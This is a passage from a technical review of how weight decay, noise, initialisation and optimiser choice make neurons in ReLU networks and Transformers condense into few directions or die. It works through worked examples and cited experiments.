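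These bends can appear even when a straight line fits the data. Suppose the inputs are −10 and 10, both with the label 2. A flat line fits them, but Shevchenko and colleagues show that the equilibrium function cannot be straight between the two points. Adding a constant coordinate for the bias makes the inputs (−10, 1) and (10, 1). A neuron that points along (10, 1) fires only on the right-hand input and bends at −0.1, and its mirror image bends at 0.1. Fitting both labels with these two neurons takes a total magnitude of about 0.4, while a flat line takes 2. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* proves that the equilibrium function for these data can bend only at −0.1 and 0.1.

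Shevchenko and colleagues also trained networks of 1,000 neurons. In one run without weight decay or added noise, the learned function had two bends, although one would have been enough to fit the data. Long training may therefore produce few bends, but not the fewest possible.

### Counting directions in higher dimensions

When inputs have several dimensions, each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* extends the result to this case and also proves that, as the noise goes to zero, the incoming weights collapse onto at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups. The hyperplane can't pass through any input, one group can be empty, and swapping the two groups doesn't count as a new split.

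For three points on a line, P is 3. We can put all three points on one side, separate the first from the other two, or separate the last from the other two. A neuron can face either way across each split, which gives six sets of points on which it might fire:

| Split | Fires on, facing one way | Fires on, facing the other way |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| 1 apart from 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
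| 1 and 2 apart from 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 |

Neurons that fire on no examples get no gradient from the data, so under weight decay they cannot stay large in any direction. This rules out one of the six cases, so the bound is 2P − 1 = 5. In general, n points on a line can be split into two groups at any of the n − 1 gaps between them, or with one group empty, so P = n and the bound is 2n − 1.

The bound increases quickly with dimension. Nine points in a plane allow up to 37 splits and 73 directions, and 1,000 points in ten dimensions allow about 5 × 10²³ directions. The bound is almost the same as the one for smallest-norm networks from de Dios and Bruna's cells, and just as loose for large datasets. But it holds for nearly any data and any initial weights, whereas the theorems on small initial weights require orthogonal inputs or similarly restrictive conditions.

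The theorem also implies that no two remaining directions have the same pattern of signs (positive, zero or negative) on the training inputs, and that each is positive on at least one input. So as the noise goes to zero, dead neurons must have almost no magnitude at equilibrium, though this is not true of training in general.

#### The runs with 1,000 neurons

The paper illustrates the theorem with 1,000 neurons and nine training points in a plane. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, and training ran for two million steps with a step size of 0.001, weight decay of 0.01 and no added Gaussian noise. To find the directions, the researchers discarded neurons whose incoming norm was below 10⁻⁸ and grouped the rest by angle. Within each group, no two directions differed by more than about 0.045°.

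They report that the incoming weights in such runs often form two sets, one near the origin with a negligible effect on the output and another with substantial norms that points in a few directions. They do not say how many neurons each set contains. In this run, weight decay alone multiplies each weight by 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁵ per step. Over two million steps, this shrinks a neuron with no gradient from the loss by a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is easily enough to explain the set near the origin.

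Other runs included Gaussian noise, and more noise made the learned functions smoother. At any positive temperature, the equilibrium density is spread over all directions, so neurons line up exactly only in the limit of zero noise. In this theory, weight decay aligns the neurons by acting as an l1 penalty on their magnitudes, while the added noise spreads out their directions.

### A few directions, but many large neurons

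The theorem allows neurons in a shared direction to have any magnitude, including zero. In a simple case, we can solve the equilibrium equation to find how the magnitudes are distributed.

Suppose there is one training example, with input 1 and label 1, and the neurons have no biases. Each neuron then has just two weights, a and w, and fires if w is positive. For neurons that fire, V is

(λ/2)(a² + w²) − |r| a w,

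so the Boltzmann density is half of a two-dimensional Gaussian, stretched along the line a = w. As the temperature goes to zero, |r| approaches λ and V becomes almost flat along this line. Neurons can spread out along it, while neurons that don't fire stay in a small region around the origin. Because entropy favours the larger region, nearly all the neurons move there. With λ = 0.01 and T = 10⁻⁶, about 99% of them fire, and only about 1% are dead and close to zero.

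Long noisy training produces strong condensation but only weak norm sparsity. The firing neurons all share one direction, and their norms follow half of a bell curve with its peak at zero. About a quarter of these neurons have less than a tenth of the mean magnitude, and the participation ratio is a third of the width. A network of 1,000 neurons would therefore have an effective width of 1 but a participation ratio of about 330.

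Training without noise would give a different histogram. If the initial weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, about half the neurons start with a negative w and never fire, so weight decay shrinks them towards zero. Even slight Gaussian noise eventually moves these neurons past w = 0, and they can then join the large group. So a noiseless run can leave far more neurons near zero than the low-noise equilibrium does, although both networks compute nearly the same function.

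The theorems first let the width go to infinity and the step size go to zero, then let training run for ever, and only then remove the noise. Shevchenko and colleagues point out that some of these limits can't be interchanged. The known bound on the error of the mean-field approximation grows exponentially with training time, so it gives little information about a network of fixed width after very long training. The time needed to reach equilibrium may also grow exponentially as the temperature falls, although their simulations converged quickly.

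The proofs also replace the ReLU with a smooth, bounded approximation and remove the smoothing and the bound later. Nobody has proved that the equilibrium densities approach a single limit as the noise disappears, so the theorem on directions applies to any limit they might have.

### Counting the weights behind each function

Portilheiro and colleagues study the equilibrium of networks with a fixed number of neurons. They use Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with equally strong Gaussian noise in every weight. If we include a penalty of λ times half the squared norm of the weights, the equilibrium probability of a particular set of weights θ is proportional to

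exp(−(L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²/2)/T).

The probability of a function is the sum of the probabilities of all the weight settings that represent it, so if two functions have the same loss, the one with the larger volume of settings is more likely. Without the penalty, these volumes can be infinite. In the network f(x) = uvx, for example, noise would carry the weights along the hyperbola uv = 1 for ever. Portilheiro and colleagues therefore keep the penalty and study what happens as λ goes to zero.

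The result depends on whether the noise level T goes to zero before λ. If it does, the equilibrium concentrates on the functions with the lowest loss and, among those, on the ones with the smallest norm. For a two-layer ReLU network, that norm is the sum of the neuron magnitudes.

If T stays positive while λ goes to zero, the volumes grow without limit, but we can compare their growth rates. In the network uvx, the volume grows like log(1/λ) for every non-zero value of the product uv. Dividing by this factor gives every non-zero product the same probability weight, so the noise doesn't favour small products. Unlike SGD's own noise, Langevin noise stays just as strong when the weights are near zero.

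#### Why the density rises for small neurons

For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the same calculation seems at first to favour small neurons strongly. Portilheiro and colleagues compare the volume of weights with the volume of functions those weights produce. The logarithm of the resulting density contains the term

−(d − 1) Σ_j log M_j,

where d is the number of inputs and M_j is the magnitude of neuron j. With d = 10, halving one neuron's magnitude multiplies the density by 2⁹, or 512.

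This factor arises because turning a small neuron barely changes the function. A neuron with ten inputs can turn in nine independent directions. Halving its magnitude halves the effect of a small turn in any of these directions, so the same range of directions covers a volume of functions 512 times smaller. The same total probability is spread over this smaller volume, so the probability density is higher.

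The same distribution has a flat density in the neurons' magnitudes and directions, apart from the effect of the loss, so a histogram of magnitudes would show no extra neurons near zero. Portilheiro and colleagues compare this to choosing points in a disc by drawing the radius and the angle uniformly. The points crowd together near the centre, because a given range of radii covers less area there, but a histogram of their radii is flat.

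A histogram of incoming norms would be even more misleading here, because almost every neuron would look large, whatever it contributed to the output. With ten inputs, most of the volume for each function comes from neurons with an incoming norm of around 3√(T/λ). If T/λ is 10,000, that norm is about 300, so a neuron of magnitude 1 has an outgoing weight of about 0.003.

### Convergence to the zero function

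In deeper networks, or networks with biases, Langevin noise can eventually make the network output zero on every input. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that the probability of this goes to 1 as λ goes to zero at a fixed positive temperature. They call it "neural heat death".

The theorem has two main conditions. The weight settings that give the zero function must occupy a positive volume, and scaling up any other function without limit must make the loss infinite. A ReLU network without biases meets the volume condition if it has at least two hidden layers. For example, if all the weights into the second hidden layer are negative, that layer outputs zero on every input, and small changes to the weights don't alter this. When the loss depends only on a finite training set, the theorem in general guarantees zero output only on that set.

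We can see why the zero function ends up with almost all the probability by first ignoring the loss. The weights would then be Gaussian with standard deviation √(T/λ), which grows as λ shrinks. A network that outputs zero still does so when all its weights are multiplied by the same positive number, so these networks keep the same share of the Gaussian's probability however large the weights become. Any other network's outputs grow as its weights are scaled up. When we include the loss, almost all of these other networks fit the data so badly that their probability vanishes. Some fit the data well, but their share of the Gaussian's probability vanishes as the weights grow.

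Portilheiro and colleagues tested this in a small simulation. The network had one input, three hidden layers of three ReLU neurons each, 24 weights and no biases. They trained it to output 0.5 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, with 512 runs at a temperature of 0.2 for each of five penalties from 0 to 0.1. Without a penalty, more and more neurons died, the probability that the whole network output zero rose towards 1, and the average loss increased. With a penalty, the final share of dead networks agreed with the theoretical equilibrium.

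The temperature in this simulation was high relative to the loss. The zero function has a loss of 0.3125, so at a temperature of 0.2 the loss makes a setting that outputs zero only about five times less likely than one that fits perfectly. At a temperature of 0.01, it would be about 4 × 10¹³ times less likely, and λ would have to be far smaller for the greater volume of dead networks to outweigh that difference.

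Heat death also doesn't make the weights small. Without a penalty, a weight that has no effect on the loss follows a random walk. In this simulation its standard deviation would grow from 0.5 to about 11 by the end of the run at time 320. The neurons stop firing while their norms grow, which is an extreme case of activation sparsity without norm sparsity.

### Why SGD may reach a different distribution

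Portilheiro and colleagues acknowledge that SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and that its steady state is generally not an equilibrium. Even when the distribution of the weights has stopped changing, the weights can keep circulating in a preferred direction, which the Boltzmann formula doesn't allow.

Langevin noise keeps changing the weights of dead neurons and of neurons whose weights are all zero, which tends to make these neurons larger, whereas SGD's noise does not affect either kind. Under weakly penalised Langevin dynamics, a neuron's incoming weights can also become far larger than its outgoing weight, but SGD tends to balance them.

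The mean-field theorems leave out SGD's own noise because, as the step size goes to zero, the noise from randomly choosing examples averages out and only the added Gaussian noise remains. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* notes that its proofs use only the Boltzmann equation and the structure of the ReLU, so they would apply to any training method that reached the same equilibrium. For other kinds of noise, researchers either haven't proved that the mean-field equation converges or don't have an explicit enough formula for its steady state.

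## How much of the sparsity comes from weight decay?

The equilibrium theorems all include weight decay, and so do most of the experiments that end with a few large neurons. Weight decay can shrink neurons that start large, including dead ones, but neurons that start tiny can stay tiny without it. How much decay contributes therefore depends mainly on how large the initial weights are and how long training lasts.

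### The threshold for growth

Suppose training minimises the mean squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights. Let e_i be the network's error on example i (its output minus the label), and let u be the direction of a neuron's incoming weights. The correlation between the errors and the neuron's output is

q = (1/n) Σ_i e_i max(0, u·x_i).

If q is negative, the network's output is on balance too low where the neuron fires, so a neuron with a positive outgoing weight can reduce the error by growing. Writing r for the norm of its incoming weights, gradient flow gives

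da/dt = −2rq − λa and dr/dt = −2aq − λr.

In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu and colleagues combine these equations to find how the magnitude A = ar changes. For a balanced neuron, a = r, so

dA/dt = −2A(2q + λ).

The neuron grows while −q is greater than λ/2 and shrinks otherwise. (The mean-field threshold was λ because the loss there was half the mean squared error.) For a dead neuron, q is zero, so only the decay e^(−2λt) remains.

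For example, take λ = 0.001, which puts the threshold at 0.0005, and suppose q stays fixed for 8,000 units of time:

| −q | Growth rate with decay | Final magnitude relative to the start | Growth rate without decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 25 | 0.0024 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| 0.0004 | −0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| 0 (dead) | −0.0020 | 0.0000001 | 0 |

Without weight decay, none of these neurons shrinks. In real training, q also changes, because growing neurons reduce the errors until −q falls to λ/2.

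This threshold is also the optimality condition for the l1 problem. When all the neurons are balanced, the penalty equals λ times their total magnitude. Increasing the magnitude of a positive neuron changes the penalised loss at the rate 2q + λ. When the penalised loss is at a minimum, this rate must be zero for every neuron in use, and it can't be negative in any direction, or adding a neuron in that direction would lower the penalised loss.

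If λ is too large, no direction reaches the threshold and the best network outputs zero. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the weight norms collapse in this way under strong decay, and that moderate decay lowers the rank of the weight matrices.

A neuron's growth rate depends only on its direction and the sign of its outgoing weight, so weight decay, like noise, can't single out one of a hundred balanced copies. This is specific to products of two weights. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization, Weight Decay, and Adaptive Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers coefficients that are each a product of K separate weights. Weight decay then acts like a penalty on the coefficients' absolute values raised to the power 2/K. With K = 3, the penalty on a hundred coefficients of 0.01 is 4.6 times the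 penalty on a single coefficient of 1. Neurons in deep networks share weights, though, so this result doesn't carry over to them directly.

### Three stages from large initial weights

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues train 200 neurons on the points −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, with labels 2/15, 0, 0 and 2/15. Two neurons generate the labels:

0.2 max(0, x − 1/3) + 0.2 max(0, −x − 1/3).

The initial weights have a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is large enough for lazy training at first. Training takes 80,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.001. Each step uses the full dataset, so there is no minibatch noise.

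| Stage | Epochs | What happens | Share of a dead neuron's magnitude left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 0 to 447 | The error falls quickly, but directions stay scattered | 91% |
| Compression | 447 to 16,000 | Magnitudes shrink, then level off | 4% |
| Condensation | 16,000 to 80,000 | Directions gather into narrow groups | 0.00001% |

The last column, calculated from the formula for dead neurons, shows that weight decay has had little effect by the time the network fits the data.

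The small errors that remain after fitting cause the later stages. They settle where the correction from the data balances the decay, at approximately

e = −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where K is the tangent kernel, I is the identity matrix and y is the vector of labels. Large weights give a large kernel, so these errors are tiny and −q is far below λ/2 in every direction. All the neurons then shrink at nearly the rate of a dead neuron.

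The kernel shrinks with the weights, roughly as e^(−2λt), so the errors and q grow roughly as e^(2λt). If the largest −q started at 5% of the threshold and kept growing at this rate, it would reach the threshold after about 15,000 steps. Once −q reaches the threshold, neurons in that direction stop shrinking, and others with the same sign turn towards it. In the experiment, −q at the two main directions levelled off close to λ/2.

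The calculated minimum of the penalised loss for these four points has neurons in two directions, with bends at about ±0.31 instead of ±1/3 and a total magnitude of 0.20 in each direction. The network's outputs differ from the labels by 0.003 to 0.004. The largest positive q is about 0.0003, in the direction of a neuron that fires equally on all the points. Neurons with negative outgoing weights turn towards this direction, but they stay below the threshold and shrink. This probably explains why Xu and colleagues found a third group of neurons, with low magnitudes, near this direction.

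The same calculation suggests that many neurons share the two main directions. About a quarter of the 200 neurons start dead, and half of the rest, or about 75, have positive outgoing weights. If all 75 join the two groups, their average magnitude is about 0.005, a third of the average at the start. In that case, decay has made 125 neurons negligible and reduced the effective width to 2, but no neuron has become large in absolute terms. Decay alone doesn't explain why the parity networks kept only six or eight neurons. With 40 inputs, far fewer neurons start near a useful direction, which may explain part of the difference.

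#### Which steps have proofs

Xu and colleagues prove that the fitting stage occurs in very wide networks that start from random weights. As the width goes to infinity, the errors reach the small values given by the formula above, while the relative change in the kernel goes to zero.

The compression theorem covers only the early part of compression. It assumes that every neuron keeps firing on the same examples, that no neuron becomes extremely unbalanced, and that q and its rate of change with direction stay small compared with λ at every neuron that isn't dead. Under these assumptions, the kernel decays and q grows at the rates described above.

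For condensation, they prove that q has at most 4n local maxima and minima for n examples with a single input, apart from degenerate cases. Neurons near a minimum gather exponentially fast if they are exactly balanced, their firing patterns stay fixed and the minimum moves slowly enough. They also prove that the minimum moves slowly once the neurons' magnitudes have almost stopped changing.

The connection between these theorems rests on the experiment, because nobody has proved that the magnitudes level off, or that enough neurons are close to a minimum when they do. The theorems also don't determine how many neurons keep an appreciable magnitude. In further runs on targets with three bends, the networks went through the same sequence but ended with more directions than the target needed.

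### The same task without decay

Xu and colleagues also trained the four-point network without decay, from both large and small initial weights:

| Standard deviation of initial weights | Decay | Fitting | Neurons after 80,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | Fast | No condensation |
| 0.12 | 0.001 | Fast | All neurons that still fire are in narrow groups, and dead neurons have almost vanished |
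| 0.005 | 0 | Slower | Two main groups, plus scattered neurons of low magnitude |

This comparison is the clearest available because it changes one setting at a time and plots every neuron's magnitude and direction. With large initial weights, the neurons condensed into two main groups only when weight decay was used. With small initial weights, the same two groups formed without weight decay, and the remaining neurons were small because they had started small.

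They made a similar comparison with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each input was a row of nine numbers that contained a pair of instructions, such as "add 5" and "subtract 2", and the network had to apply both to the number just before the pair. They left two of the sixteen possible pairs out of training. They trained two copies of a two-layer Transformer with AdamW for 400 epochs each, starting from the same weights, one without weight decay and one with a decay of 0.8.

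The query and key matrices determine how strongly each position in the input draws on the others. With weight decay, the norms of these matrices shrank in both layers and their rows became aligned. Accuracy on the two unseen pairs was also much higher than without decay.

The comparison changes only the weight decay, but it consists of a single pair of runs. Xu and colleagues report the norm of each whole matrix instead of the norms of its rows, so the result supports condensation in Transformers but doesn't show that a few rows became much larger than the rest. The rows are also not ReLU neurons, and the three-stage theory doesn't cover Transformers.

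### From lazy training to a large margin

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that the change from lazy training can be sudden. They multiply a fixed set of initial weights by a large factor α and use a small decay λ. For a long time, the weights are approximately

αe^(−λt) × the fixed initial weights.

Their norm falls, but their direction hardly changes. The network's output depends on products of weights, so while the weights are large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data. This stops being true when αe^(−λt) falls to about 1, at time

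t = (log α)/λ.

With α = 100 and λ = 0.001, that is about 4,600 units of time. Halfway through, every weight is a tenth of its original size, and each neuron in a two-layer network has a hundredth of its original magnitude. Since all the neurons shrink by the same factor, the histogram of their relative sizes does not change.

Shortly after the transition, the weights come close to a solution of the KKT conditions for maximising the margin in classification, or for minimising the norm in regression. As before, these conditions don't guarantee the best solution. The proof also requires the network's output to be a smooth function of its weights, which excludes ReLU networks, and to be zero at initialisation.

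The effect on sparsity is easiest to see in a diagonal linear network. Before the transition, the network finds the classifier with the largest margin for a given sum of squared coefficients, which tends to use many inputs. Afterwards, the KKT conditions are those of a problem whose best solution minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, which favours few inputs. Lyu and colleagues trained such a network on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs, only three of which were relevant to the task. It fitted the training set quickly, and its test accuracy later jumped to 100%. On a task whose correct rule used many inputs, test accuracy started at 100% and later fell to almost 50%.

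They also trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97, using full batches. With weight decay of 0.0001, the network fitted the training set within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten million. Without decay, test accuracy also reached 100%, but only as the training time rose from about 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. They simulated such long times by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. This result fits with the margin growing very slowly without decay. They report accuracy but not the sizes of individual neurons, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two networks had similar norm sparsity.

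*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a more general result about small decay for a fixed starting point, assuming that training without decay would converge. As λ goes to zero, training first follows the path it would have taken without decay. Then, at times of order 1/λ, it drifts along the set of solutions it has reached, in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

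With learning rate η, this second phase takes place after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, the time decay alone takes to shrink a weight to 37% of its size. That is 10,000 steps for the four-point network and five million for the network trained on addition modulo 97. Both networks changed most visibly after at least one such period. A much shorter run behaves almost as if it had no weight decay.

### Weights that the loss does not use

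In overparameterised networks, some weights often get no gradient from the loss. Xu, Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each coefficient is a product of weights and some coefficients don't affect the loss. If training starts from large weights, those coefficients keep their initial values without weight decay, but any small decay brings them to zero. Dead neurons behave in the same way. A surplus neuron that still fires does get a gradient, so the example doesn't show that it would keep its size without decay.

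Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) study the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*. The simplest case is a corner pixel that is blank in every MNIST digit. The gradient for its weights is proportional to the pixel's value, which is always zero, so only weight decay can change them.

Without weight decay, a neuron's weights from inputs that are always blank keep their initial values, which affects how we measure its size. Suppose a tenth of the inputs are always blank, and training shrinks all of the neuron's other incoming weights to zero. Its incoming norm would still be about √0.1, or 32%, of its initial value, although it no longer responds to any training input. Its magnitude would also stay above zero unless its outgoing weight reached zero.

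If an irrelevant input varies, each step of gradient descent in a linear network multiplies its first-layer weights by a factor slightly below 1, but this shrinkage stops if the neuron stops affecting later layers. Beneventano and colleagues show that minibatches add shrinkage, which grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size. In diagonal linear networks, noisy labels can sustain this shrinkage until the weights vanish.

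In a ReLU network, different examples activate different neurons. A neuron's weight on an irrelevant input can grow if the remaining errors happen to correlate with that input on the examples that activate the neuron. The paper proves that weight decay removes the weights on irrelevant inputs exponentially fast in both linear and ReLU networks. It also proves that training without decay does not remove them in general. However, removing an input removes only one weight from each neuron, so all the neurons can stay large.

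### Low-rank layers

Decay also limits how long a weight matrix retains earlier updates. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) uses this to explain why trained layers often have low rank. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank 1. A batch of B examples therefore gives an update of rank at most B.

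They add a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights, without the factor of ½, so each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2ηλ. After enough steps, only recent batches matter. If the ratio of the matrix's norm at successive steps approaches 1, the matrix eventually lies within a relative error ε of one with rank at most

B log(2/ε)/(2ηλ).

The bound doesn't depend on the layer's width or on the data. (For a convolutional layer, it is multiplied by the number of image patches the filter covers.) But it is very loose. With B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008, the values Galanti and colleagues used for a layer of width 10,000, it gives a rank of about 7,100 for an error of 30%. With a more usual batch size of 128 and weight decay of 0.0005, it exceeds two million.

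Their experiments support the trends better than the exact numbers. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank, and other architectures gave similar results. Without weight decay, batch size and learning rate barely affected the rank. SGD's noise and weight decay worked together here, so the whole effect shouldn't be attributed to either one.

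Low rank is weak evidence for norm sparsity. A layer with only five non-zero neurons has rank at most 5, but a layer of 1,000 identical non-zero neurons has rank 1. The neurons don't have to be identical either, since any number of them can point in different directions within the same plane, which gives a rank of at most 2.

### Which effects remain at zero decay?

The experiments and proofs support different answers for different effects:

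| Effect | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| Some neurons stay tiny while others grow | Yes, from tiny initial weights | Yes |
| Neurons gather in a few directions | Yes, from small initial weights, and in some classifiers after long training | Also from large initial weights in regression |
| Neurons fire on fewer inputs | Yes, with label noise or large steps | Yes |
| Surplus neurons that start large shrink towards zero | In simplified models with noise, but not clearly measured in ReLU networks | Yes |
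| Dead neurons shrink | No | Yes |
| Smaller batches lower the rank of a layer | Barely | Yes |

The early sparsity in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* belongs in the first row. Near the points that the weights approach early in training, the norm of each neuron's incoming weights is proportional to the norm of its outgoing weights, so a neuron with small weights in one layer also has small weights in the other.

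We can estimate how much decay could have contributed in a particular run by calculating e^(−2ηλT), the share of its magnitude that a neuron without a gradient would keep after T steps. After 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and decay of 0.0001, the share is 98%, so any neurons near zero must have become or stayed small for another reason. In the parity runs, the share was only about 0.015% by the time test accuracy was perfect.

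A small share doesn't prove that decay was responsible, because the same neurons might have been small without it. Settling this requires a matching run with zero decay that records each neuron's magnitude. Of the studies above, only the four-point experiment includes one.

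## Do deep networks and other optimisers show the same pattern?

Deep networks can also end training with many neurons that contribute nothing, but the number depends heavily on the optimiser and on how it applies weight decay. Most of the evidence concerns silent or rarely firing neurons, and only a few studies measure the neurons' size.

### What depth changes

Many deep networks contain normalisation layers, which change what a neuron's size means. Batch normalisation subtracts the minibatch mean from a neuron's weighted input and divides the result by the minibatch standard deviation. It then multiplies this normalised input x̂ by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β, so a ReLU neuron outputs max(0, γx̂ + β). Doubling the incoming weights also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same.

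The incoming norm therefore doesn't measure how much the neuron contributes. Gradient flow keeps this norm constant, because the loss doesn't change when the incoming weights grow or shrink together. The rescaling freedom moves to γ and β on one side and the outgoing weights on the other. Transformers instead usually normalise the whole vector entering a block, so each hidden neuron keeps its rescaling freedom.

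Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. If every neuron in such a layer shrinks to zero, the input still reaches the later layers, whereas in a plain network nothing would. A residual network can therefore lose a whole layer of neurons and still function.

Most current language models replace the plain ReLU with a gated activation. In the common SwiGLU version, a neuron computes

h = SiLU(g·x) (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

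A SwiGLU neuron has two incoming weight vectors, g and u, as well as its outgoing weights. Multiplying u by a constant and dividing the outgoing weights by it still leaves the function unchanged, but rescaling g changes it. When the weights are small, SiLU(z) is close to z/2, where z is the dot product of g and the input, so the neuron's contribution is roughly a product of three weights instead of two. As with the squared ReLU, small differences between neurons should then widen as the neurons grow. Weight decay should also favour one neuron over many small copies, as it does for coefficients that are products of three weights. The language-model studies below don't test either prediction.

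### Silent filters in convolutional networks

Mehta, Kim and Theobalt trained image classifiers with batch normalisation and ReLUs in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). Their main network has seven convolutional layers with 1,856 filters in total. A filter applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it plays the role of a neuron.

They counted a filter as inactive if its largest output over the whole training set was below 10⁻¹² or, by a second criterion, if |γ| was below 0.001. The two counts almost always agreed, so the filters with almost no output also had a small |γ|. Setting the inactive filters to zero didn't change the test error.

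The results depended on both the optimiser and the type of penalty. An L2 penalty adds λθ to the gradient of each weight θ before the optimiser computes its step. Weight decay, in the narrower sense used here, shrinks the weight separately after the step. The table gives the share of filters with a small γ:

| Optimiser and penalty | Inactive, CIFAR-10 | Test error | Inactive, CIFAR-100 | Test error |
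|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, none | 0% | 11.3% | 0% | 40.1% |
| SGD, L2 of 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD, L2 of 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |
| Adam, none | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, weight decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |

Without a penalty, neither Adam nor SGD produced any filters with a small scale. With an L2 penalty of 0.0001, Adam lost 70% of the filters on CIFAR-10 and SGD lost none, at similar test error. SGD lost filters only when the penalty was strong enough to reduce accuracy.

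The penalty alone can't explain this difference. With the momentum used here, SGD with an L2 penalty of 0.0001 would shrink a scale that gets no gradient from the loss by about 0.01% per step. Training ran for about 310,000 steps before the learning rate dropped, enough to shrink that scale by a factor of e³¹. Since SGD lost no filters, all of them must have kept receiving gradients from the loss.

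Mehta and colleagues attribute the difference to how selective the filters are. A filter with positive γ fires only where x̂ exceeds −β/γ. In the sixth layer, Adam learned a negative β for every filter, so each fired on no more than half of its inputs, while some of SGD's filters fired on more than half. A selective filter gets gradients from fewer examples, but the penalty acts on it at every step. Why Adam learns more selective filters remains unexplained.

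The effect of batch size is consistent with both explanations. On TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, the share of inactive filters under Adam was 63% with batches of 20, 48% with batches of 40 and 26% with batches of 120. A larger batch is more likely to contain an example on which a selective filter fires, but its gradient is also less noisy.

Harder tasks left fewer filters inactive. When the researchers trained the network on rendered objects, cluttered backgrounds lowered the inactive share from 70% to 57%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the share was 0.2% or less. VGG-16, a larger network, still had 292 inactive filters out of 4,224 convolutional filters on ImageNet, or about 7%.

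On CIFAR-10, the share of inactive filters rose with network width, from 23% in a network with 480 filters to 51% with 960 and 70% with 1,856. That leaves about 370, 470 and 560 active filters, so the number of active filters grew by about half while the total nearly quadrupled.

### Why Adam's penalty is so effective

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the loss gradient is very small, the L2 term λθ dominates both averages, and the result of the division is close to 1. The weight then moves towards zero by about one learning rate per step, whatever the value of λ. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 1 nearly vanishes in about 1,000 steps. Under SGD with the penalty above, it would still have 90% of its initial value.

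Sager and colleagues generalised this to the condition that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large compared with the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient. In their modular-addition network, that part is the L2 term. They tested the condition by rescaling the gradient of every neuron in the first hidden layer to the same length, without changing its direction. The participation ratio of the outgoing norms rose from about 154 to 254 of 256 neurons, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

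Two further runs showed that how evenly the norms are spread depends on the ratio of each neuron's gradient to its L2 term, not on the gradient's length alone. When the researchers rescaled only the L2 term for each neuron, the norms were spread just as evenly. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's original ratio, the participation ratio stayed at 57% of the layer.

The timing also suggests that the penalty caused the inequality in outgoing norms, which in this network developed after fitting rather than during an early race. The participation ratio was 99.7% of the layer when the network first fitted its training data. It had fallen to between 59% and 67% by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and it changed little afterwards.

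They also replaced Adam with eight other optimisers. Seven of them, all with the same L2 penalty, gave participation ratios between 47% and 61% of the layer. The eighth, Nero, which rescales the gradient separately for each neuron and had no weight decay, gave 98.6%. When the gradient was normalised in groups of eight or more neurons, the ratio stayed near 60%, because neurons in the same group are rescaled by the same factor, and one that gets half the gradient of its neighbour still does so afterwards.

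As in the convolutional networks, wider layers had more neurons in use, but these made up a smaller share of the layer. The participation ratio was 30 in a layer of 32 neurons and 332 in a layer of 2,048.

The most direct measurement in a language model comes from the same study. In a model with 30 million parameters trained with Adam and an L2 penalty, 24% of the hidden units had outgoing norms below a tenth of their layer's mean. Balancing the penalty for each unit reduced the share to 1.3% and lowered the validation loss. With AdamW's decoupled weight decay, the share was 0.9%. Large language models are usually trained with AdamW, so the 24% figure is a poor guide to them.

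Some small networks also did not concentrate. The participation ratio was 99% in a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images and about 96% in a standard Transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW.

### Neurons that die and rarely revive

Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, counted dead neurons in a ResNet-18, a residual network with 3,904 convolutional filters, trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam. They treated a filter as dead if its activations stayed below 0.01. The number of dead filters rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. Higher learning rates produced more dead filters, up to a significant fraction of the network.

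They attribute this to neurons dying more easily than they revive. While a neuron fires, random gradients keep moving its weights, and one of these moves may leave it inactive on every example. Its gradient is then zero, so it can fire again only if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs.

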